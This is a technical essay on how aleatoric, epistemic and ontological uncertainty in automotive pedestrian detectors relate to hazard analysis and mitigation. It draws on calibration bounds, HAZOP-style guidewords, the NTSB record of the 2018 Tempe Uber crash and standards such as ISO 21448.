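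The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) states that conformal prediction mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, and that its guarantee can fail when conditions change unless developers extend it to handle epistemic uncertainty. The warning is right, but the first claim is too narrow, because the held-out scores reflect every kind of mistake the network makes on those images, including mistakes that better training would prevent.

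### What the calibration data must look like

Both methods need correctly labelled calibration cases that resemble the ones the car will meet and that the developers didn't use for training. The conformal guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, which means that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The Clopper-Pearson bound requires each case in a group to be an independent draw from the conditions that the group covers.

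These datasets can contain many fewer independent cases than images. Groß and colleagues had 392 series of photographs for calibration, which they expanded by applying 28 weather settings to each. Images of the same sign share its scratches, background and position. If the errors depended mostly on the sign, the number of independent cases would be closer to 392, and even with no errors in 392 cases, the data would support a bound of only 1.7%. A team that films ten colleagues on a test track for an hour has the same problem, because all the frames show the same ten people.

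Wrappers are less sensitive to the mix of conditions in the data, because each group has its own bound. If one encounter in 50 on ordinary drives is on an unlit street, collecting 6,900 such cases would take about 345,000 encounters. The team can collect them much faster by driving at night on purpose, provided that the cases within the group remain typical. The ordinary conformal guarantee requires the right mix, because its threshold depends on it.

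Even a correct bound for a group hides differences within it. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 people in the group "unlit street, dry" wore dark coats, and that all four errors involved them. The group's bound is 0.74%, but the detector missed 4% of the people in dark coats. If 40% of the group wore dark coats in winter, its error rate would rise from 0.2% to 1.6%, more than twice the bound, even with the same street, weather and detector. The tree would not reflect the change because none of its questions is about clothes.

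The team can group people by clothing beforehand, but the car cannot do so on the road because it cannot see the coat of someone it has missed. The 4 misses among 100 people in dark coats give an upper bound of 14% on the miss rate, which the car could use on every dry, unlit street. That bound is very cautious, but staged tests can lower it. If the true rate is 4%, 2,000 independent encounters with people in dark coats would bring the bound below 6%.

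## Which kind of uncertainty signals a hazardous deviation?

Neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty reliably signals a hazardous deviation, because both describe only a network's output, and a hazard also depends on the situation and on what the rest of the software does.

A car's perception system picks up a faint shape at the far end of a car park, 60 metres to the side of the road. If all ten networks of its ensemble output a probability of 0.5 that it is a pedestrian, the aleatoric estimate is at its maximum, but the car can drive past safely whatever the shape is.

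The person in the dark coat, for whom all ten networks output 0.01, is the opposite case, a hazard without measured uncertainty. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) point out in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that even a correct output can be dangerous. Their example is a component that finds lane markings for a car that steers itself. Roadworkers have removed the old markings, but traces remain. The component accurately locates the traces and measures the distance to them, and the car steers out of its lane. The estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may both stay low, because the traces look like the markings in the training images. A test of how well an uncertainty score ranks errors would also miss this case, because the output counts as correct.

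Smith and colleagues therefore use separate limits to decide whether an output is accurate and whether it is safe. Suppose a distance counts as accurate if it is within 1 metre of the truth. If the detector places a person at 21.4 metres when she is at 20.6, the output is accurate, but a car that needs 21 metres to stop and brakes at the last moment won't stop in time. Placing her at 50 metres when she is at 60 is inaccurate but harmless. These examples are conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often such cases occur.

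### Five guidewords for the night-time detector

The table lists which of an ensemble's uncertainty estimates should rise while the car can still stop, and which might stay low. Few of the entries are supported by a study.

| Guideword | Likely to rise beforehand | May stay low | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (the person goes unreported) | Aleatoric if too little light reaches the camera; epistemic if the networks disagree about dark coats | Both, if all the networks learned that dark coats are road | Reasoning |
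| As well as (a shadow reported as a person) | Epistemic, for the class | Aleatoric, for the position, because a false box can have sharp corners | Feng and colleagues found high epistemic values on many false vehicle detections; the rest is reasoning |
| Other than (the person reported as a litter bin) | Epistemic for unusual objects; aleatoric if two classes look alike in the dark | Both, if the object closely resembles the wrong class | Feng and colleagues found high epistemic values on many vans and trucks; the rest is reasoning |
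| Late (first report when the car can no longer stop) | Aleatoric, which grows with distance | Epistemic | Feng and colleagues measured both trends for vehicles seen by lidar; the link to late reports is reasoning |
| Intermittent (the report comes and goes) | Possibly neither, in any single image | Both, because the contradiction lies between images | Reasoning |

For the deviation "No", a warning also requires the software to keep regions with low scores. For "Late", the trend in the aleatoric estimate with distance is of little use as an alarm. If the estimate is high for every object 60 metres away, it doesn't distinguish a person the detector will find at 40 metres from one it will find at 15.

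Detecting an intermittent deviation requires comparing outputs over time. Suppose the ensemble gives 0.95 to "pedestrian" in one image and 0.95 to "litter bin" in the next, with the remainder on the other class. Each prediction has 0.29 bits of entropy. Their average is 50/50, which has 1 bit, so the disagreement between the two images contributes 0.71 bits. This is the mutual information formula with images in place of networks, so it can be computed with a single network. One switch is weak evidence, since a closer image often corrects an error made at a distance, but repeated switching is a reason to slow down.

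### From a wrong output to an unsafe action

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how a safety-related failure develops. A cause, such as limited training data, produces an insufficiency in the trained model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the insufficiency as a wrong output. The wrong output leads to a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it and the system acts unsafely.

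In the running example, the cause is a shortage of night-time images, and the insufficiency is that the network gives dark coats the same features as bare road. The triggering condition is a dark coat on an unlit street, and the wrong output is the failure to report the person wearing it. The car hits her only if nothing downstream, such as a lidar check of the lane, detects her.

Epistemic uncertainty fits this chain well because the insufficiency is in the network before any pedestrian appears. Aleatoric uncertainty fits less well because a dark image can make a network fail even if it has no insufficiency. Burton lists ontological uncertainty and changes in operating conditions among the causes.

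An uncertainty signal takes effect in later processing, of which Burton gives three examples: redundant calculations, plausibility checks and suppressing outputs for unfamiliar inputs. Suppression is risky in a pedestrian detector because the software misses a person if it deletes a correct but uncertain detection.

Burton also shows how to make requirements specific enough to test. The requirement "Detect a pedestrian in the road" has to specify the distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many wrong classifications in a row the system can tolerate. At 20 images a second and 50 km/h, the car travels about 3.5 metres during five missed images in a row. The team can check this figure against the guideword "Intermittent".

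### What the planner does with uncertainty

When the detector does report an object, the planner can turn uncertainty into a safety margin. Shah and colleagues built a planner that receives a forecast of each road user's position as one or more normal distributions, each with mean μ and covariance Σ. For each one, it draws the ellipse

(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ β

and enlarges it by the dimensions of the two vehicles. The car must stay outside the result. The constant β sets the probability that the road user is inside the ellipse, and is 5.99 for 95%. With a standard deviation of 1 metre in every direction, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of 2.4 metres. If the forecaster wrongly reports 0.5 metres, the radius shrinks to 1.2 metres, and the circle contains the road user only 53% of the time.

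The formula uses the total spread, so the planner does not have to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but the spread must be the right size. In one scene, Shah and colleagues compared two forecasters that differ only in whether they receive the class probabilities of nearby objects. The forecaster that receives them produced better calibrated forecasts, and the car kept to its lane. With the other, the car swerved sharply to avoid badly calibrated forecasts.

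On a dataset that includes class probabilities, the forecaster that uses them also had a smaller average position error over three seconds (0.63 metres against 0.72, counting the best of five samples). Driving in simulation improved too, but those tests used scenarios from nuPlan, a driving dataset without class uncertainty, so the improvement may not come from passing on uncertainty about an object's class.

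A second system carries uncertainty about other road users' intentions, their future positions and the car's own position through to the planner. According to *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026), it had no collisions in 100 simulated trials, though its true collision rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. A planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 36% of trials, and one that limited the probability of a collision collided in 10%. The system lost its guarantee against collisions when the researchers removed information about any one of the three uncertainties.

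Better use of uncertainty in planning helps with "Other than" deviations and errors of position. It helps with "No" deviations only if the detector also passes on uncertainty estimates for road that appears empty, because a missed person has no forecast.

### Deviations of the uncertainty signal

If the car slows down whenever it is uncertain, the uncertainty signal becomes part of the safety design and can go wrong like any other output. Qi and colleagues rely on such a signal for one mitigation in their underwater-vehicle example, but none of the eleven nodes they analyse is an uncertainty estimate. A team can fill this gap by applying guidewords to the signal. The entries below are inferences from the weaknesses of the estimates described in earlier sections.

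| Deviation of the signal | Possible cause | Consequence on the night-time street |
|---|---|---|
| Absent (No) | The detector discards the region before anyone computes its uncertainty | The planner treats the lane as free |
| Too low (Less) | All the networks learned the same mistake | The car keeps its speed towards the person |
| Too high (More) | Harmless but unfamiliar shopfronts or reflections | The car brakes for nothing and a following car may hit it; engineers may then raise the alarm threshold |
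| Late | The networks run one after another, or the software waits for several images | The car starts to brake too close to the person |
| Wrong kind (Other than) | The network's noise estimate absorbs errors that come from rare training images | The team buys a sensor when labelled images would have helped |

The length of a delay can decide whether the car stops in time. If the uncertainty estimate rises when the person is 25 metres away, the car can stop in its usual 21 metres. If the signal arrives half a second late, the car has travelled another 7 metres and hits her at about 22 km/h.

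Attributing uncertainty to the wrong kind does harm only later, when the team uses its records to choose a remedy.

Whether a value is too high or too low depends on how the planner uses it. Deglurkar and colleagues treat any intelligent decision-making stage as recalibrating the estimates it receives against the costs to the whole system. A planner can double its threshold to compensate for an estimate that is always twice as large as it should be, but no single threshold can correct an estimate that is twice as large only on wet roads. To test whether a signal is worth having, they propose disturbing the system's input in many ways and recording all the disturbances for which the average cost stays below a limit. A design that uses the signal is more robust than one that doesn't if it tolerates a larger set of disturbances.

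### The Tempe collision

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018 shows several of these deviations in one record. She was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the Uber test vehicle was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Investigators from the NTSB, the US agency for transport accidents, reconstructed what the software computed:

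| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
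| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It also discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her class, so it could not infer that she was steadily crossing the road, although the sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds.

Molloy and McDermid assigned the guidewords "Late" and "Intermittent" to the crash, but "Other than" also fits the record. At 2.5 seconds before impact, about 48 metres remained, and the car could have stopped in under 30 at the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. It recognised the emergency only at 1.2 seconds, with about 22 metres left. The design then suppressed braking for one second because Uber was concerned about false alarms. After that, it allowed only a gradual slowdown because full braking could no longer prevent the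 collision. If the brakes had reached the limit at once, the impact speed would have dropped from about 39 mph to roughly 17. This estimate is optimistic because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up.

The classification "other" was a crude uncertainty signal, since it meant that the software could not identify the object. The planner treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. In 5.2 seconds, an object moving at walking pace covers almost 8 metres, enough to move from the turning lanes into the car's lane. A more accurate uncertainty estimate would not have helped, because the planner would still have treated unidentified objects as stationary.

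### What the record shows about the kind of uncertainty

The NTSB's timeline contains labels and predicted paths, but no class probabilities or uncertainty estimates. The labels contradicted each other over time, but this doesn't establish whether the software was uncertain at any one moment, because a classifier can switch between two labels and give each a high confidence.

Some evidence suggests the uncertainty was not mainly aleatoric. The NTSB found that the streetlights lit the road well enough and that nothing blocked the view. Uber also reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, which classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact. If the new software worked from the same sensor data, those data were enough to identify her.

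The simulation may have used a reconstructed scene, which could be easier to classify than the original recording. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation of the sensor data from the crash, whereas the final report describes one that included the surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. Uber also ran the simulation itself. It had changed the software in several ways after the crash, so the simulation does not show whether more training images, a different combination of the sensors or some other change made the difference. The result therefore does not establish how much of the original uncertainty was epistemic.

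Part of the problem lay outside the classifier. The software assigned likely goals to objects, such as following a lane, but it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. No uncertainty estimate from the classifier would reveal that omission. It resembles ontological uncertainty in that the forecasting model could not represent what happened, but Uber's staff knew that people crossed mid-block. The company's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered such crossings and were trained for them.

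Other safeguards failed too. The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving to avoid radar interference.

### Uncertainty among the analysts

Hazard analysts can also be uncertain, and a network's uncertainty estimates don't measure this. Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, divide analysts' ignorance into known uncertainty, which they are aware of, and unknown uncertainty, which they are not. In their example of an imagined safety meeting before a flight trial, the managers have a known uncertainty, a missing equipment specification, but never follow it up. A junior engineer worries that the pilot may be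 distracted but doesn't mention it because he is unsure whether it matters, so his concern is never recorded.

The mid-block pedestrians in Tempe look more like a case of missing specification, because people at Uber knew about them and the design still didn't account for them. In a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, PBL comments that a hazard identification process would surely have exposed the unsuitable object categories. That is an opinion formed in hindsight, and the software did have a pedestrian class, but it had no goal for pedestrians who cross mid-block.

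Qi and colleagues' analysis of the model's life cycle is one place to look for such gaps. They apply guidewords to steps such as data collection and labelling, and redefine "Part of" to mean an incomplete definition or setting. A team could use this guideword to ask whether the list of classes or goals is incomplete. The life-cycle level also covers labelling mistakes, which count as latent hazards because they cause no harm until they reach the vehicle.

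Leong and colleagues compiled a reference list from more than 30 safety-related topics to help analysts notice what they have overlooked. It has six headings: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. The human entries include distraction and complacency, which the NTSB later found in the Tempe crash. Leong and colleagues warn against relying on the list too heavily, since there will be other causes. They found in their evaluation that the method can fit into existing analyses, and they consider it plausible that it increases safety assurance.

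For the night-time detector, the team could record a known uncertainty like this: "We have not tested whether either estimate rises for people pushing bicycles on unlit streets. The perception team will test this on a closed track before the car drives routes where people cross mid-block."

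## Which mitigation does each kind call for?

The usual remedies for aleatoric uncertainty change the input or what the car has to decide from it, because the input does not contain the answer. They include a better or additional sensor, another look, a lower speed, more distance to react, and a narrower operating design domain. For epistemic uncertainty, the team can collect the images missing from the training set and retrain the network, add a second model that learned differently, or let the car hand over to a person or a more cautious fallback. Ontological uncertainty concerns something nobody listed, so the team monitors the car in use and revises the class list and the hazard analysis.

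De Jong and colleagues illustrate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with two photographs. The first clearly shows an unfamiliar object, so the remedy is to ask a human or a better model. In the second, something hides the object, so the remedy is to take a new picture, because an expert cannot see it either. In practice, the estimates do not follow this division well. The epistemic estimate rises for both objects, while the aleatoric estimate falls for the unfamiliar object and rises for the hidden one. A system that consults a person whenever the epistemic estimate is high would therefore also send that person pictures nobody can classify.

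They add that people often have information the model lacks, so a person may do better even when only the aleatoric estimate is high. For example, a remote operator who knows that a bus has just stopped behind the parked van can guess that someone may step out from behind the van.

### Prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting

Gansch and Adee sort the remedies differently, by adapting a scheme engineers use for faults. Prevention keeps the uncertainty out of the design, for example by restricting the operating design domain. Removal reduces it, during development or after release. Tolerance lets the system work safely despite the uncertainty, and forecasting estimates how much remains, which developers need to know before release. The table applies the four means to the night-time detector. Its entries are illustrations and do not come from their paper.

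| Means | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Ontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Drive more slowly on unlit streets, or avoid them | Keep to the kinds of street that the training images cover | Keep to fenced roads, where few unexpected objects appear |
| Removal | Add a thermal camera or a lidar | Collect images of dark coats on unlit streets and retrain | Review surprises from the fleet, then extend the class list and the hazard analysis |
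| Tolerance | Brake early enough for a second, closer look | Add a second model with different training data, or a cautious fallback | Stop for anything solid in the lane, whatever its class |
| Forecasting | Measure the misses that remain on unlit streets | Measure whether misses still fall as the training set grows | Estimate how often new kinds of object appear |

Gansch and Adee would start with prevention, because it makes further measures unnecessary. They expect prevention and removal to be insufficient on public roads, where nobody can foresee everything, so the system also needs tolerance. For ontological uncertainty, they prefer removal during use, and they doubt that tolerance helps much because developers can only build in what they know. The lidar check in the table is a partial exception, because it can stop the car for a deer even if the system has no class for deer. It would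 not help with a hole in the road, where the lidar would detect no solid shape above the surface.

Engineers can estimate part of the ontological uncertainty from fleet data. The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If reviewers identify 100,000 objects on the road and 20 types appear only once, the next object has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a type they have never seen. The estimate assumes that the fleet keeps driving in similar conditions and that the recordings include the objects the detector missed.

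Gansch and Adee also show how an analysis can separate the remedies before release. Their example is a camera with a classifier that recognizes only cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it encounters are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. They list its output for each in a probability table. The classifier labels 90% of pedestrians correctly and 0.5% as cars, and it reports nothing for 4.5%. They assign the remaining 5% to "car or pedestrian" because they don't know which label the classifier would give. The share of pedestrians it labels correctly is therefore between 90% and 95%, and more testing narrows that range.

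The classifier reports nothing for 70% of unknown objects. Unknown objects are only a tenth of all objects but 63% of those it misses (or up to 66%, because one row of the published table adds up to 0.9 instead of 1). More images of cars and pedestrians could therefore remove at most 37% of all misses. For the rest, Gansch and Adee recommend studying the domain more thoroughly and extending the model. The probabilities are invented, but a team could fill in the same table from its own tests.

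### Whether to brake, and what to do next

The car can decide whether to brake without knowing the kind of uncertainty. Let p be the probability of a pedestrian, and suppose a needless hard brake has a loss of 1 and a collision a loss of 1,000, instead of 100 as in the earlier example. The threshold for braking then drops from a p of about 1% to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The expected losses from braking and not braking are both linear in p, so only the average of p over the networks matters. That average is 0.2% whether all ten networks output 0.2% or one outputs 2% and the others zero. The car should brake in both cases, although only the second has a noticeable epistemic estimate, though a small one.

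A less disruptive action is justified at an even lower probability. If the possible person is 60 metres away, the car can brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and still stop in about 55 metres, including reaction time. If braking this way for an empty lane counts as a loss of 0.1, it is justified once p exceeds about 0.01%.

These thresholds are far below the probabilities at which most tests check a detector. Every network outputs 1% for the missed person in the dark coat, which is ten times the threshold for hard braking, so this car would brake for her. It would also brake for every patch of empty road that gets 1%, which means 99 needless stops for each person if the outputs are calibrated. The cost figures justify these stops, but they leave out the driver behind, who may not stop in time. The calculation also needs a trustworthy probability, and establishing one this low takes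 thousands of error-free test cases.

The kind of uncertainty could matter for the next step, when the car has slowed and the software must decide whether to wait for more images. Suppose the detector is wrong on one image in ten, and the software takes the majority answer from five images in a row. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

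or 0.86%. If the same cause spoils all five images, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as a single image would be.

| Cause of the errors | Kind | Between images | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensor | Aleatoric | Changes | 0.86% |
| Fog, or a van that hides the person | Aleatoric | Mostly stays the same | Up to 10% |
| Too few dark coats in the training set | Epistemic | Mostly stays the same | Up to 10% |

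The usual advice to take another look when uncertainty is aleatoric is therefore right only for the first cause. When causes are mixed, the worst one accounts for nearly all of the remaining error. For example, if four of the ten percentage points come from a shared error and the other six from independent errors, the majority is wrong 4.2% of the time.

Real errors seem to be strongly correlated. In the traffic-sign study, the majority answer after ten images was still wrong 3.69% of the time. If the errors had been independent, it would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

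Another image helps when something relevant has changed since the last one, which depends more on distance and angle than on the number of images. A closer image can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, and it may also resemble the training images more, which reduces epistemic uncertainty. The car has time to wait for a closer image only if it drives slowly enough.

### Four patterns for using an estimate

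The software also needs a rule for turning an uncertainty estimate into an action. Groß and colleagues describe four such rules, or architectural patterns, and test them on a truck that follows another truck. The safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance, which depends on how well the leader's tyres grip the road. A learned component estimates this grip as a friction coefficient. Underestimating it is the dangerous error, because the leader can then brake harder than expected.

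Without a friction estimate, the follower has to assume the highest possible friction, 1.1. At 70 km/h the leader would then stop in 17.5 metres. If friction is only 0.8, the leader needs 24.1 metres, and the follower could safely drive 6.6 metres closer.

The patterns differ in whether the component passes on one value with its uncertainty or a whole distribution, and in whether the limit on acceptable uncertainty is fixed or depends on the situation. The table gives the average safe gap in a simulation for two reaction times.

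| Pattern | What it does with the estimate | Gap, 0.1 s | Gap, 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (worst case) | Always assumes a friction of 1.1 | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | Accepts the value if its uncertainty is within a fixed limit, otherwise uses the worst case | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | Does the same with a limit that depends on the situation | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
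| Safety margin selector | Picks from the distribution a value whose uncertainty is within a fixed limit | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | Does the same with a limit that depends on the situation | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

A single uncertainty estimate fixed at design time shortened the gap only to 13.7 and 32.4 metres. The distribution brought a larger gain than the adaptive limit. The supervisor only accepts or discards a value, while the selector always finds a margin that suits the conditions.

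For the pedestrian detector, the dangerous error would be overestimating the distance. Suppose the estimate is 30 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the acceptable uncertainty is one in 100,000. Assuming a normal distribution, the selector passes on the distance 4.26 standard deviations below the mean, which is 21.5 metres. The car needs 21 metres to stop, so it brakes almost at once. A supervisor that receives "30 metres" would reject it, because there is a 50% probability that the person is closer. The component therefore has to subtract a margin first, and one fixed margin is too large for some images and too small for others.

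Groß and colleagues set the limit at one in 100,000 if a driver was supervising and one in a million if not. The limit could also depend on speed, since a slow collision does less harm. They cite a warning in ISO 26262 that dividing situations very finely must not lead to inappropriately low safety requirements. Otherwise, a team could divide the night into so many rare situations that each seems to need little protection.

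None of the four patterns uses the cause of the uncertainty, which is consistent with the braking calculation. They also don't identify what to repair, so the software has to record the image and the conditions whenever a supervisor rejects a value or a selector adds a large margin.

The gains depend on an accurate component. In the simulation, with a friction estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the patterns brought no benefit over assuming the worst case, because the limit of one in 100,000 would put the safe value at about 1.33, above the physical maximum of 1.1. The simulation also assumed that the stated distributions were correct. To establish a bound of one in 100,000 at 99.9% confidence by counting errors, a team would need about 690,000 independent, error-free cases in each group of conditions. Groß and colleagues leave open how to treat estimates that depend on each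 other, whether from successive moments or from different components.

### Side effects of retraining, second models and handover

Remedies for epistemic uncertainty can create new hazards. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), warns that new training data change a network's behaviour on all inputs, not only on those it got wrong. These changes are unpredictable and probably introduce new errors. The team therefore has to repeat its tests after every update and may have to repeat parts of the hazard analysis.

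Even a successful fix can do harm overall. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of people by day and 5% on unlit streets, and one encounter in 50 is on an unlit street. Retraining on more night images lowers the miss rate on unlit streets to 2% but raises the daytime rate to 0.2%.

| Misses in 100,000 encounters | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unlit streets (2,000 encounters) | 100 | 40 |
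| Everywhere else (98,000 encounters) | 98 | 196 |
| Total | 198 | 236 |

A team that checked only the night images would release the worse detector. The team could avoid choosing between the detectors by using the new network only on unlit streets, if the car can reliably identify them.

Adelard also cautions that training a second model on the same data in a different order, or on different subsets, may provide some diversity but has an unpredictable effect. If the requirements are incomplete or the training data are wrong, the systems have to differ much more. In Gansch and Adee's analysis, a common cause like this can appear as a shared parent in the diagram, for example one labelling team whose mistakes reach both networks. For the person in the dark coat, a second network helps only if its labels or sensor differ from those of the first.

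A car often lacks the time to hand control to a human. If the driver needs five seconds to look up and take over, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time, but the dark shape first appears only 60 metres away. Adelard says that supervision works only if the operator can recognise the need to intervene and still reach a safe state, and notes that organisations often add a person mainly to carry the liability. Asking a human is therefore more useful after the drive, when annotators can label the images on which the networks disagreed.

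### When the record names the wrong kind

Many mitigations work for both kinds of uncertainty. Driving more slowly reduces the danger whatever the cause, and a thermal camera with its own detector can find people whom the ordinary camera misses because of too little light or too little training. But more training images can remove only epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the detector misses 50 of 1,000 people on unlit streets. More night images prevent every miss caused by a gap in the training set, and a thermal camera finds 77% of the people the first camera misses.

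| Causes of the 50 misses | Left after more night images | Left after a thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| 40 from weak light, 10 from gaps in training | 40 | About 12 |
| 10 from weak light, 40 from gaps in training | 10 | About 12 |

If most of the misses come from gaps in training, the images do about as well as the camera and add no hardware to each car. If most come from weak light, a team that buys images spends months on labelling, and its system still misses 40 people. The epistemic estimate can make this mistake more likely, since it also rises when something hides the object.

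The opposite mistake is to accept a known gap in the training data as noise. A network's noise estimate can also encourage this mistake, because it absorbs errors on kinds of image that are rare in the training data. British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a team that writes "irreducible" in its record is claiming that no reasonable measure would help. Making that claim for the second row would leave 40 misses that a few weeks of night driving could have removed.

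Mistaking a gap in the training data for noise is probably more dangerous than the reverse, because it is harder to discover. A team that buys more images to overcome a sensor limit will see that the retrained detector is no better. A team that has closed the hazard entry has no reason to retrain, so it never gets evidence that it was wrong. It can guard against this by running a small retraining experiment before it records any uncertainty as irreducible.

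### What standards and regulators say about kinds of uncertainty

ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a fault, sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the scenarios are known to the developers and whether they are hazardous (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* describes the aim as reducing the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. The measures it names include better sensors, redundancy, changes to what the system does, fail-safe mechanisms such as emergency braking, and testing.

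The standard's "unknown" does not mean the same as "epistemic", because it refers to what the developers know, whereas an epistemic estimate refers to what the network learned:

| Scenario | Status for the developers | Kind of uncertainty for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Dark coat, too little light for the camera | Known, hazardous | Aleatoric |
| Dark coat, gap in training that the team has found | Known, hazardous | Epistemic |
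| Dark coat, gap in training that nobody has noticed | Unknown, hazardous | Epistemic |
| Animal that nobody considered | Unknown, hazardous | Ontological |

The first two scenarios fall in the same area of the standard but need different remedies, so a team that follows the four areas still has to find the cause.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, applies the standard's model to learned components. A known triggering condition is an input known to reveal a weakness in the trained network. An unknown one is an input that developers left out of training and testing, perhaps because they thought a feature irrelevant or because the surroundings changed. The paper traces the weaknesses to the complexity of the surroundings and the task, inaccurate or incomplete data, and the complexity of the network.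 It places ignorance of how the system and its surroundings work at the far end of its scale and equates it with ontological uncertainty. Only someone outside the system with other knowledge can resolve this ignorance, which supports the usual remedy of monitoring in the field.

The same paper reports that ISO 21448 is the basis for ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which was then in development and was published in 2024. How the two documents connect to uncertainty estimates remains a research question. Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers from 2018 to 2023 and suggested future work on what uncertainty in learned perception implies for this kind of analysis.

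Adelard's advice to the nuclear regulator concerns other machines, but much of it applies to the car. Adelard observes that a learned component's failures are systematic in principle, since the same input gives the same wrong answer. But engineers can rarely predict which inputs will cause a failure, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat failures as random. A fault tree can therefore include the probability of missing a dark coat even when the cause is epistemic. This is reasonable for calculating risk, but it can mislead a team that takes "random" to mean "irreducible".

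Adelard sorts automatic monitors by whether they observe the component's inputs, internal state or outputs. Uncertainty estimates mostly fall in the internal-state group. Adelard says a confidence value is at best an approximation, and that engineers should not interpret it as a probability or base reliability calculations on it. That rules out using an ensemble's raw output in the braking calculation. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on monitors that detect out-of-distribution inputs, because they depend on the same training data as the component. It recommends that the hazard analysis explore what happens when such inputs cause a failure.

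Where monitoring isn't feasible, Adelard suggests changing the conditions to suit the component, for example by installing extra lighting and checking that the light level stays sufficient. On the unlit street, lamps would let the ordinary camera see the dark coat and make the scene look more like the training images, so the team would not need to know which kind of uncertainty had caused the miss.
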